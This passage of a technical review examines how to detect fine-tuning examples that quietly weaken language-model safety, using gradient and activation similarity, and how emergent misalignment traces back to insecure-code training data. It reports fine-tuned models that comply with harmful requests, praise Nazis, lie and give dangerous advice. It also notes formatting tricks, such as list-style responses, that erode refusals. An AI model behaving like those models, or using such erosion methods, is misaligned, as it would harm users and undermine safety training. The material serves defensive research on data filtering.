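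The target pools in these tests were about half positive. In a pool where 5% of examples are positive, an error rate of 5.6% would be worse than flagging nothing, which would have an error rate of 5%.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried a realistic task in which the negatives shifted. They trained on a public collection of email from 2005 and tested on another from 2007. The spam had changed, and so had the legitimate mail, which came largely from Enron in the first collection and mostly from a university server in the second. When spam made up 40% of the companion pool, the two-step method misclassified 25.1% of the test emails and nnPU misclassified 40.9%. Full supervision reduced the error to 0.6%, so the emails were easy to classify with labels.

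The two-step method still helped, but it fell 24.5 points short of full supervision, a far wider gap than in the tests with fixed negatives. The shift in legitimate mail is probably a major reason.

### A companion pool for fine-tuning data

Hammoudeh and Lowd had in mind problems such as spam and malware, where attackers change their methods quickly while ordinary email and software change slowly. The closest equivalent in fine-tuning would be a case where a company has an older batch of data from the same customer and suspects that damaging examples have entered the data since. No published experiment appears to test the method on fine-tuning data.

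The older batch could contain openly harmful examples but no benign-looking eroding ones. Because the references are all openly harmful, the first step removes only openly harmful examples from the companion pool, and any packing lists that weaken safety stay in the stand-in set of harmless examples. If such lists are as common there as in the fine-tuning pool, they produce no surplus, and the estimate of π falls back to 0.2%, as it did with one pool. This is a serious obstacle, because ordinary collections such as Alpaca and Dolly already seem to contain many benign-looking eroding examples. The method is therefore better suited to finding a new attack than to finding damage already present in everyday data.

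A searcher could check a candidate companion pool by removing the openly harmful examples, training a model on the rest and measuring the attack success rate. The sentiment dataset SST2 would probably pass this check, since it did little damage to Llama 2. But SST2 contains no recipes or arithmetic, so its harmless examples are very different from those in an ordinary fine-tuning pool, and the second assumption fails.

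Even a small difference of this kind can greatly reduce precision. Suppose 3,000 of the 95,000 harmless examples in the fine-tuning pool are about beekeeping, and the companion pool has none. The expected number of harmless beekeeping examples is then zero, so the method counts all 3,000 as surplus and assigns each a 100% chance of being eroding. The how-to lists rank below them because fewer than half of those are eroding. If the searcher removes the 5,000 highest-ranked examples because π is 5%, at least 3,000 will be harmless, and the precision can't exceed 40%.

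Estimating π would not reveal the mistake. Only 92% of the fine-tuning pool matches the harmless examples in the companion pool, so even a perfect estimator would give a π of 8%.

The searcher could limit the problem by comparing the pools one subject at a time. Then it wouldn't matter if one pool had more travel questions than the other, as long as the harmless travel questions were alike. The beekeeping examples would have no counterpart, but the searcher could set them aside as untested instead of deleting them. Differences within a subject, such as longer answers or a new format, would still produce a false surplus.

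### Other assumptions about the shift

Some methods for two populations assume that the populations differ in a narrower way. *Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data* (2025) considers the case where each class keeps its distribution and only the share of positives changes. Benign-looking examples that weaken safety break that assumption if they appear only in the fine-tuning pool, because the positives there then have a different distribution from those in the other population.

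*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) covers *covariate shift*, in which the mix of examples changes but the relation between features and labels does not. This assumption is more plausible for fine-tuning, since a list that weakens safety in one pool will probably do so in another. One correction is to weight each companion example by u(x)/v(x), so that kinds more common in the fine-tuning pool count for more. But weighting can't make up for a kind of eroding example that the companion pool lacks. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested a method of this type, called PUc, on the disjoint tasks. Its error rates were 17.1% on MNIST, 18.5% on 20 Newsgroups and 33.1% on CIFAR-10, lower than nnPU's but much higher than the two-step method's.

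Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) note in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* that the kind of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabeled data. Their method works without identifying it, but requires some data from the target population. The method learns from two unlabeled sets with different, known shares of positives. PU learning is the special case where one of those shares is 100%. To adapt to the target population, the method needs two more such sets from that population, though these can be small.

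For a fine-tuning pool, the extra data might be a few confirmed eroding examples that are representative of those in the pool, including the benign-looking ones. The searcher could instead split the pool into two parts with different shares of eroding examples, but would have to know both shares and ensure that each class had the same distribution in both parts. A searcher who has only openly harmful references has neither kind of data.

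### A trusted clean set

If the companion pool contains no eroding examples at all, πᵥ is 0 and the first subtraction disappears, along with any need for the references. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the searcher can then learn directly from the clean set and the fine-tuning pool. The task becomes *novelty detection*, which means finding examples that differ from a set known to be normal. The probability that an example is eroding is

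p(y = 1 | x) = 1 − (1 − π) n(x) / u(x)

Scott and Blanchard, in a paper that Bekker and Davis cite, argue that unlabeled data "definitely help" with novelty detection. A detector that has only the clean set can flag an example only because it is rare there. Adding the pool lets the searcher check whether that kind of example is more common in the pool than in the clean set. If it is equally rare in both, n(x)/u(x) in the formula is 1, and the example's probability of being eroding stays at 5%.

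The clean set must be fairly large. With 1,000 clean examples, an estimate that 5% of harmless examples are how-to lists has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. That amounts to roughly 650 lists in the fine-tuning pool, which is small compared with a surplus of 4,250. But if another kind of example makes up 1% of the harmless data and has a surplus of only 100, the standard error is about 300 examples, so the searcher could not reliably detect the surplus.

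A whole set is easier to certify as clean than individual examples are, because the searcher can train a model on the set and measure the attack success rate. A low rate would not prove that every example is harmless, because refusals in the set could offset damage from other examples. The safe references still can't serve as the clean set, although some gradient-based detectors use them in another way.

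*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) analyzes a related problem, in which the labeled examples are representative but the unlabeled data come from a different population. The only requirement on the unlabeled data is that they cover the target population. In the simplest form of this condition, no set of examples is more than 1/σ times as common in the target population as in the unlabeled data, for some constant σ. If half of the unlabeled data came from the target population and half from an irrelevant source, σ would be 1/2.

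Treating the unlabeled data as negatives and minimizing the error can fail in this setting. Lee and colleagues' algorithm instead looks for a classifier that accepts nearly all the labeled positives and as few unlabeled examples as possible. It repeats the search on regions where the previous round may have done badly, then accepts only the examples that every round accepted. They prove that this works for any family of classifiers with limited flexibility, as long as one classifier in the family makes no errors. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gives faster algorithms for unlabeled data that follow a many-dimensional bell curve.

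Openly harmful references don't meet the requirement that the labeled examples be representative. A clean set might meet it if the searcher treated "harmless" as the positive class. The condition on the unlabeled data would then be easy to satisfy, since the searcher already has the fine-tuning pool. But the clean set would have to represent all the harmless examples in that pool, including the 3,000 about beekeeping.

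## Do the hidden examples resemble the references inside the model?

The hidden examples resemble the references to some extent. Training on a packing list may change a model in a similar way to training on instructions for fraud, even though the two texts have little in common. Several groups have ranked ordinary fine-tuning data by how closely its gradients or activations match those of harmful references, and training on the top-ranked examples usually weakens safety far more than training on random ones. But the resemblance is faint, and most of these methods also need safe references to detect it.

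### Overlap depends on the features

Whether SCAR holds, and whether the references overlap with the hidden examples at all, depends on the features x that the classifier receives. If x is the full text, the propensity of a packing list is zero, because nobody would choose it as a harmful reference. If x is only the amount by which one training step on the example lowers the model's chance of refusing, some packing lists might have the same x as some instructions for fraud. A few of the eroding examples with that x would then be references, so the propensity would be above zero.

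Researchers have tried two sources of such features. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text, and they show how the model represents an example before training on it. The *gradient* of an example's loss measures how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, so it shows how a training step on that example would move the weights.

### Gradient similarity

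He and colleagues derive their measure from a single training step. Let z be an example from the pool, z′ a harmful reference and ℓ(z; θ) the loss on z, which is low when the model with weights θ finds the response probable. One step of training on z with learning rate η changes the weights to

θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

For a small step, the new loss on the harmful reference is approximately

ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · (θ′ − θ)

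Substituting the first line into the second gives

ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θ)

The left side is how much the loss on the harmful reference falls. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on z makes the harmful response more likely, even if z is about packing. If the gradients are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on the harmful response.

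The approximation covers one small step at the start of training, and it concerns the probability of particular harmful responses, which is only a proxy for the attack success rate (ASR). Because raw dot products favored short examples, He and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same length. This turns the dot product into a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. They also used only the first ten tokens (words or parts of words) of each response, because the opening usually shows whether a model is refusing.

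### A hundred examples from Alpaca and Dolly

He and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Llama-2-7b-Chat. Their references were ten harmful pairs about illegal activities and the same ten requests with safe responses. After using keywords to remove openly harmful examples and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, they picked 100 examples from each dataset by gradient similarity. They picked another 100 by activations, comparing the model's final hidden state at the last token of the response. These are the ASRs after training, averaged over five runs:

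| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 chosen by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Full dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The same Alpaca examples also weakened safety in other models. Fine-tuning on those chosen by activations gave an ASR of 57.0% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 25.9% for random examples, and 49.3% on Gemma 7B, compared with 34.2%. The damage therefore doesn't depend entirely on one model's weights.

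The gradient method has had mixed results on Llama 2's successors. Li and colleagues used it to choose 1,000 Alpaca examples for Llama 3 and measured an ASR of 49.0% on DirectHarm4, compared with 25.0% for random examples. With Llama 3.1, the chosen examples gave an ASR of 11.0%, lower than the 22.5% for random ones. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Llama 3.1 test and found almost no difference, with 28.5% for the chosen examples and 26.25% for random ones.

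The similarities are tiny. He and colleagues report an average cosine with the harmful references of 0.05 for list examples, 0.01 for GSM8K (grade-school math problems), and about −0.04 for random examples. The list examples are therefore at about 87 degrees to the harmful references and the random examples at about 92, both close to a right angle.

Small differences between group averages can still be reliable, because the average for random examples varied by only 0.003 from one sample to the next. Individual examples must vary much more. If each sample contained 100 examples, the standard deviation for a single example would be around 0.03, and many harmless examples would match the references as well as some lists do.

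### Why harmful references alone gave a bad ranking

The gradient results above used both harmful and safe references. He and colleagues averaged the gradients of each set and scored an example by

g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

where g(z) is the example's gradient and g_harm and g_safe are the two averages. They also tried ranking by similarity to the harmful references alone, then trained on the 100 examples at each end of the ranking:

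| Dataset | References | ASR, top 100 | ASR, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Dolly | Harmful and safe | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With only harmful references, the ranking failed on Alpaca and was reversed on Dolly, so removing the top-ranked Dolly examples would have deleted some of the safest data and kept some of the worst. This matters for PU learning, which uses no safe references.

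He and colleagues suspect confounding factors but don't identify them. A little algebra suggests where to look. Let c be the average of g_harm and g_safe, and let d be half the difference between them, so that

g_harm = c + d
g_safe = c − d

Ranking by harmful references alone uses g(z) · c + g(z) · d, while ranking with both sets uses 2 g(z) · d. The requests are the same in both sets, so c reflects what the two kinds of response share, such as subject and style, and d reflects the difference between complying and refusing. If pool examples differ more in their similarity to c than to d, the harmful-only ranking mostly reflects subject and style. This explanation is an inference, since the experiment didn't measure c and d separately.

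The choice of harmful references also matters. With ten references about hate speech and their safe counterparts, fine-tuning on the top 100 Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 40.2%, compared with 11.1% for the bottom 100. This gap was in the expected direction but much smaller than with references about illegal activities.

### Lists and arithmetic

With references about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca examples asked for a list. With references about hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were math or unit-conversion questions. He et al. then selected such examples by keyword, without gradients. Fine-tuning on 100 random list examples gave an ASR of 39.4%, and fine-tuning on 100 random math examples gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for Alpaca examples in general.

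To test format more directly, they also took 100 random Alpaca pairs and rewrote the responses as lists, for example by adding "1." at the beginning. The ASR after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Since the subjects stayed the same, the format must account for most of the increase. This may be because a model trained to start with "1." is less likely to start with "I'm sorry", and the first few words strongly affect whether it refuses.

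Activations were less reliable than gradients on math. When He and colleagues ranked GSM8K by activations, the top 100 examples gave a lower ASR (18.3%) than the bottom 100 (47.3%). Ranking by gradients gave the correct order, with 53.4% for the top 100 and 19.4% for the bottom 100. The model learned about the same amount of math from each of the three sets of 100 chosen at random or by gradients, so a filter might reduce the damage without losing much of the benefit.

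### SafeTulu

In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues got better results from harmful references alone. They used gradient similarity to make SafeTulu, a version of Tulu 3 without the 20% of examples that best matched unsafe responses. Storing a full gradient for each of nearly a million examples would be impractical, so they compressed the gradients:

1. They ran every Tulu 3 example and every unsafe reference through a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and computed gradients only for its last four blocks of layers.
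2. They reduced each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 matrix by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.
3. They approximated each matrix by two vectors of 32 numbers, u and v, and so stored 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.
4. They grouped the unsafe pairs into clusters with similar gradients.
5. They scored each Tulu 3 example by its similarity to the nearest cluster and removed the highest-scoring fifth.

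The similarity between two examples is the sum over layers of (u · u′)(v · v′), which equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients. Computing the features for all of Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

Reddy and colleagues compared SafeTulu with the full dataset and with three other ways of removing 20%. They removed examples at random, by a language model's safety grades, and by He and colleagues' method with both harmful and safe references. These are the ASRs with adversarial suffixes, averaged over three training runs:

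| Model | Full Tulu 3 | Random removal | Model judge | He and colleagues' method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest ASR on every model, including three from different families than the model that supplied the gradients. Reddy and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 22%" for the three small models. That figure is the relative drop for Qwen, whose ASR fell from 47.7% to 37.0%. Scores on tests of knowledge, math, coding and medicine mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

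SafeTulu's margin is smaller on the 8B model, which was already much harder to attack. Its ASR was 2.7 percentage points below random removal, compared with 15 points for Qwen. It was only 1.7 points below the judge, with a standard error of about 0.9. On ActorBreaker, a second test that starts with innocent questions and leads the model toward a harmful answer over several turns, the 8B model's ASR was 37.7% with SafeTulu and 43.7% with random removal, so the larger model still shows some benefit.

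The gradient filter deleted about 40% of two parts of Tulu 3 meant to make models safer. The judge removed 33% of one and 44% of the other, so the problem isn't unique to gradients. The gradient filter did keep some refusals, such as one about dogfighting that suggested legal ways to spend time with dogs.

The rest of the removed data is harder to characterize. In one collection of math solutions, examples containing a Python error message were 1.7 times as likely as average to be removed. Simple requests to write a Python function were over-represented among the examples removed from another collection, as were word problems with the arithmetic told in prose in a third. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce immediate compliance, but only as a possibility, because they didn't train models on these kinds of data separately.

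### Why harmful references may have worked this time

No experiment has isolated why harmful references alone worked for SafeTulu but failed for He and colleagues, so any explanation is an inference. The clusters are one possible explanation. Averaging 43,469 unsafe responses would blend fraud, violence and hate speech into a single direction that may match none of them well. Comparing each example with its nearest cluster avoids this. Such blending might also explain why He and colleagues' method had so little effect in the SafeTulu comparison, where Reddy and colleagues averaged the references across all subjects. He and colleagues had used a single category, which they thought reduced noise.

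He and colleagues also took gradients from only the first ten tokens of each response, while Reddy and colleagues used the whole example but only the last four blocks of layers. Late layers may be especially informative. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that after training on 100 benign examples, the loss on refusals became about 11 times as sensitive to one set of weights in the final layer. For a science quiz used as a comparison, the factor was only about 1.2.

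The two studies also defined success differently. He and colleagues needed the top 100 examples to be damaging, while Reddy and colleagues needed the top fifth to contain more damaging examples than the rest. A ranking could mislead at the extremes and still be useful for removing a fifth of the data.

Clustering doesn't remove c, the part of the gradient that compliant and refusing responses share. A refusal of a request about pornography may match an unsafe answer simply because both are about pornography. In a pool of mostly math, code and conversation, this confusion would mainly affect the examples meant to improve safety, which is consistent with what the filter removed.

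Ranking examples by their gradients doesn't always separate those that weaken safety more from those that weaken it less. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compared randomly chosen benign examples with those whose gradients conflicted most and least with safety, and all three groups weakened safety by similar amounts.

### Activations at a sensitive layer

Li and colleagues' method, LARF, avoids the slow work of computing gradients by comparing activations at a single layer. To find the layer, they wrote 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill time". They strengthened or weakened each layer's weights by 10% or 20% and counted how many of these requests the model refused. The layer with the largest effect on refusals was the 13th in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and the 18th in Qwen 2.5.

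LARF then averages the activations of 100 harmful references at that layer, and does the same for 100 refusals of the same requests. An example's score is its cosine similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the refusal average. Li and colleagues also tried scoring with the harmful references alone. As with gradients, this ranked the examples less well. The top 1,000 damaged safety less than they did with both sets of references, and the bottom 1,000 damaged it more.

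The full method separates the two ends of the ranking well. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the top 1,000 Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 49.5% on DirectHarm4, while the bottom 1,000 gave 0.25%. Random examples gave 22.5%, and the ASR before fine-tuning was 13.25%. With Dolly, the top examples gave 84.0%, the bottom 3.75% and random examples 54.0%.

The highest-ranked Alpaca examples tended to be long lists of points. For Llama 3, 52% of the top 1,000 had this format, compared with 28% of the dataset, and their responses averaged 354 tokens, compared with 138. In contrast, SafeTulu's filter removed clearly shorter examples in 6 of 11 major parts of Tulu 3. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the pools and models differ, but they suggest that the detectors respond partly to length and format, which may or may not be what weakens safety.

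Li and colleagues also tested removal on task-specific data, taking 10,000 examples about coding, medicine or math and removing the 2,000 that LARF ranked highest. With coding data, Llama 3's ASR was 22%, compared with 28% after random removal. With math data, it was 18%, compared with 18.75%. With medical data, the method lowered the ASR of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from 26.25% to 20.25%, but changed it by less than one point for Llama 3 70B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They acknowledge that filtering cannot fully prevent the loss of safety and that their results depend on the quality of the references.

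### Compliance and the recognition of harm

Zhang and colleagues' detector, DataShield, also uses activations, but it looks specifically for a tendency to comply. They began by asking what benign fine-tuning changes inside Llama 3, and defined two directions in its activations:

- The *harmfulness direction* is the difference between the average activations for 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, measured at the end of the request.
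- The *compliance direction* is the difference between the average activations for harmful answers and for refusals of the same requests, measured over the response.

In the middle layers, the harmfulness and compliance directions were nearly at right angles, which suggests that the model represents the two separately. Zhang and colleagues then gave the DirectHarm4 requests to the model before and after benign fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted the activations considerably toward compliance but only slightly along the harmfulness direction. Harmful and harmless requests also remained clearly separated in a two-dimensional plot of the activations.

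A clear separation in a plot doesn't prove that the model still uses the distinction when it answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* provides some independent evidence that it does. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew even stronger. Starting the response with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the attack success rate without changing the weights, which would be surprising if the model had lost the ability to recognize harmful requests.

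DataShield scores each pool example by how far its response lies from the model's own response along the compliance direction:

score = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

Here y′ is the response in the pool, y is the response the model would have given, h is the average activation over a response, and v is the compliance direction. Generating y for every example would take too long, so the method replaces h(y) with the activation at the end of the request. It uses the layer at which compliant and refusing responses are easiest to tell apart, which was the 14th in both Llama models and the 19th in Qwen 2.5. These layers are next to the ones that LARF found in a different way.

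To check the score, Zhang and colleagues compared it with GPT-4's compliance ratings across several datasets and found a correlation above 0.9. But those datasets paired requests with clear acceptances or refusals, and for Alpaca and Dolly they inserted stock phrases such as "Absolutely! I'd be delighted". Telling an acceptance from a refusal is easier than ranking thousands of ordinary helpful answers by how much training on them weakens safety.

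Selection tests are therefore more informative. With Llama 3 and Alpaca, DataShield's top 1,000 examples gave an ASR of 63.75% on DirectHarm4 and its bottom 1,000 gave 1.5%, compared with 36.75% for random examples. Its advantage on Dolly is harder to judge because the reported results for random examples differ. Zhang and colleagues report 21.5% with Llama 3.1, whereas Li and colleagues report 54.0% with similar training settings. DataShield's 84.75% exceeds the first figure by 63.25 percentage points but the second by only 30.75.

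Open-ended questions and brainstorming made up most of the top of DataShield's Dolly ranking, while questions that the model could answer from a supplied passage were more common at the bottom. At least one of the top examples was not harmless, since it explained how to fake a fever to skip school.

### How much safety removal preserves

Zhang and colleagues also removed DataShield's top 20% from samples of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest. The last column shows how much of the increase in ASR on DirectHarm4 this prevented:

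| Model | Data | Before fine-tuning | Unfiltered | Filtered | Increase prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | Dolly | 12.75% | 79% | 60% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 | Alpaca | 11% | 61.75% | 32.5% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 | Dolly | 11% | 80.5% | 47% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% | 26.75% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.25% | 39% |

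DataShield produced the lowest ASR of the five filters tested in all six cases, but most of the damage from Dolly remained in every model. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the filtered data still produced an ASR nearly five times that of the original model.

The comparison lacks a random-removal control, but another filter, GradSafe, provides a rough substitute. GradSafe, originally a detector of unsafe requests, removed the same amount of data from Dolly and lowered Llama 3.1's ASR only from 80.5% to 78.75%, so having less data probably explains little of DataShield's effect. The Dolly results for Qwen 2.5 should be treated with extra caution because the unfiltered figures may be a copying error. On all three safety benchmarks, they match the figures for Llama 3 after filtering with He and colleagues' method.

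### Methods that use no harmful responses

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks examples by their losses. It gives each pool example an adjustable weight and searches for weights such that a model trained on the weighted pool also performs well on a separate safe dataset. The algorithm trains one model on the safe dataset and the weighted pool together, and another on the weighted pool alone. If an example has a higher loss under the first model than under the second, fitting it probably conflicts with fitting the safe data, so the algorithm lowers its weight.

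The method needs no harmful references, but it needs a large safe dataset. In the main experiments, Shen and colleagues used 112,000 ordinary instructions and responses, which are closer to the trusted clean set used in novelty detection than to a set of refusals. To save memory, they also left out the second model and assumed its losses would be near zero. This version lowers the weight of examples that the first model fits badly, whether because they conflict with safety or because they are hard.

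SEAL did well when the pool contained openly unsafe data. Shen and colleagues mixed 22,000 potentially unsafe examples with 90,000 ordinary ones, then fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 80% that SEAL ranked highest. For harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred this model's responses to those of a model trained on the whole pool 69.3% of the time. The figure was 56.3% for a model trained on a random 80%.

On a benign pool, SEAL's advantage over random selection largely disappeared. The preference rate for harmful requests was 52.6% with SEAL and 53.5% with random selection, although SEAL was about two points better on a second test of helpfulness and safety. The safe dataset in this experiment was a cleaned version of Alpaca, which may contain examples that weaken safety. Li and colleagues' comparison with LARF doesn't settle how well SEAL finds such examples, because they report exactly the same ASR for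 SEAL's top and bottom 1,000 examples in each of 18 tests, which is very unlikely with two different training sets.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, use harmful requests but no reference responses. They measure safety by the model's preference for starting its answer with "I", as in "I can't help", over "Sure":

S = logit("I") − logit("Sure")

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. An example is suspicious if a training step on it would lower S. To check this, the method compares the gradient of the example's loss with the gradient of S. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a small learning rate, the average of this comparison over training approximates the effect of leaving the example out, though the error can grow with the number of training steps. In practice, they make this comparison only on the initial model,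 using a single harmful request.

Hu and colleagues also choose the cutoff without references. If two overlapping bell curves fit the scores much better than one, the method treats the higher-scoring group as harmful. It then removes that group, retrains the model, and adjusts the cutoff if the model fails a test of safety or usefulness. This kept the ASR below 6% when they added harmful datasets to ordinary ones. But the method can find a harmful group only if its scores are reasonably distinct, and the scores of benign-looking examples that weaken safety may shade gradually into those of harmless data.

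Another method selects outliers from a benign dataset without any harmful references. Hu and colleagues cite work in which training on 100 such outliers weakened safety.

### What a PU learner would still have to assume

SCAR might not hold even if a standard PU estimator used gradients or activations. A PU classifier learns what distinguishes the references from the pool, and the references are about crime while most of the pool is not. With thousands of gradient or activation features, the classifier could learn to detect the subject and ignore compliance. It would then give packing lists low scores, as a classifier trained on the text would.

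Ranking by a fixed direction, as DataShield does, removes that freedom. The safe references help define the direction because they cover the same subjects as the harmful ones.

Suppose that the searcher reduces every example to one feature, its match with the compliance direction, and that the invented pool and its 1,000 references divide up as follows:

| Match | References | Openly harmful | Benign-looking eroding | Harmless | Propensity |
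|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 600 | 120 | 480 | 0 | 50% |
| Moderate | 300 | 60 | 2,400 | 9,500 | 11% |
| Weak | 100 | 20 | 1,920 | 85,500 | 5% |

The propensity is the share of eroding examples in each row that are references. For the first row it is 600 / (600 + 120 + 480), or 50%. The propensity is above zero in every row, so the positivity condition holds, which it never did with the full text. But SCAR still fails, because the propensity is ten times as high in the first row as in the last.

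A method that assumes SCAR would therefore underestimate π. The strong matches include 60% of the references and 0.6% of the pool, so best-bin estimation would put π at 1%, apart from sampling error. That is closer to the true 5% than the 0.2% obtained from text, but still far too low. Removing the strong matches would eliminate 600 eroding examples and no harmless ones. Removing the moderate matches as well would eliminate another 2,460 eroding examples, but also 9,500 harmless ones.

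Inverse-propensity weighting could now correct the bias. Dividing the number of references in each row by its exact propensity gives 1,200, 2,760 and 2,040, which add up to all 6,000 eroding examples. With the full text, the same calculation gave only 1,200. But the propensities in the table depend on the numbers of benign-looking eroding examples, which a real searcher doesn't know.

The searcher would have to assume these propensities or estimate them from benign-looking examples already known to weaken safety. One possible source is the set of rewritten lists from He et al., which clearly weaken safety as a group. The searcher could use their features to measure how strongly one kind of benign-looking example matches the compliance direction, but error messages or arithmetic problems might match it quite differently.

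## What if the harm appears far from the subject of the training data?

A searcher can sometimes trace harm back to training data on a completely different subject, but usually only after training, because the references that worked best in published tests were harmful answers from the damaged model itself. Methods that don't need such answers can work well when the data and the harm are close in subject, but they become unreliable when the two are far apart.

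### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which the assistant answers coding requests with insecure code, though the users never ask for security flaws and the assistant never mentions them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The attack success rate doesn't measure it directly, because it counts compliance with harmful requests, and these models gave harmful answers to innocent questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

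The reported rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions picked afterward for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

To check that the flaws in the code were responsible, Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and saw no such effect. Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They asked each model the same eight questions 30 times and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers:

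| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code damaged all four models far more than secure code, which did some damage to the two Qwen models. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both training runs. Those two models each have over 200 billion parameters.

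### Insecure code in gradient space

The secure and insecure examples look very similar, which makes them a good test for a detector. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues took 6,000 examples of each kind and checked whether gradients could separate them. They used two models that other researchers had already trained on insecure code. One was based on Mistral Small 24B and the other on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists as one of the two models most affected in the original study. The test had three steps:

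1. Ask the misaligned model questions unrelated to code, and keep the answers that a Claude model judges to be clearly misaligned.
2. Compute gradients for those answers and for all 12,000 code examples.
3. Score each code example by its average gradient similarity to the harmful answers.

Reddy and colleagues measured the ranking by its AUC, with insecure code as the positives. They also computed the gradients with the original models, before any training on insecure code, and tried each model with the other's harmful answers:

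| Model computing the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. A value below 0.5 means that secure examples tend to rank above insecure ones. At 0.247, a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one only about a quarter of the time, so removing the top-ranked examples would mostly delete secure code. Reversing the ranking would give 0.753, but someone without labels wouldn't know to reverse it.

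Suppose a filter removes the highest-scoring fifth of a pool in which 5% of the examples are insecure code and the rest are secure code. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the filter would catch about 73% of the insecure examples at an AUC of 0.865, 31% at 0.604, 14% at 0.431 and 4% at 0.247. Removing a random fifth would catch 20%.

The results from before training are the relevant ones for a filter, and they are poor. The references were still harmful answers from the misaligned models, so the choice of references doesn't explain the poor results. Even a searcher who had those answers in advance would have learned little from the original model's gradients. A different model size might not have helped either. Among the original Qwen2.5-Coder models, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

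SafeTulu did benefit from the gradients of an undamaged model. Reddy and colleagues suggest that insecure code is linked to unrelated harm less directly than the examples they filtered from Tulu 3 are linked to a general loss of safety. The link from insecure code would therefore depend more on the particular model and its training.

The AUC after training may also be high because the misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. A model's gradients on examples it has trained on may differ from its gradients on new ones. Testing a model trained on the secure code would help rule this out. A removal test would be more direct, since it would show whether the high-scoring examples had caused the harm.

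### Tracing bad advice by retraining

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran removal tests of this kind in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions misaligned. To find the examples responsible, they sampled ten answers to each question from the misaligned model and had another model rate them.

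They then estimated each training example's *influence*, meaning how much it contributed to the misaligned answers. The standard formula is

influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the training example's loss, ∇φ is the gradient of the behavior under study, and H describes how the gradient of the total loss changes as the weights change. Without H, the formula amounts to comparing gradients. Paulo and colleagues found that plain gradient similarity worked almost as well and was much faster.

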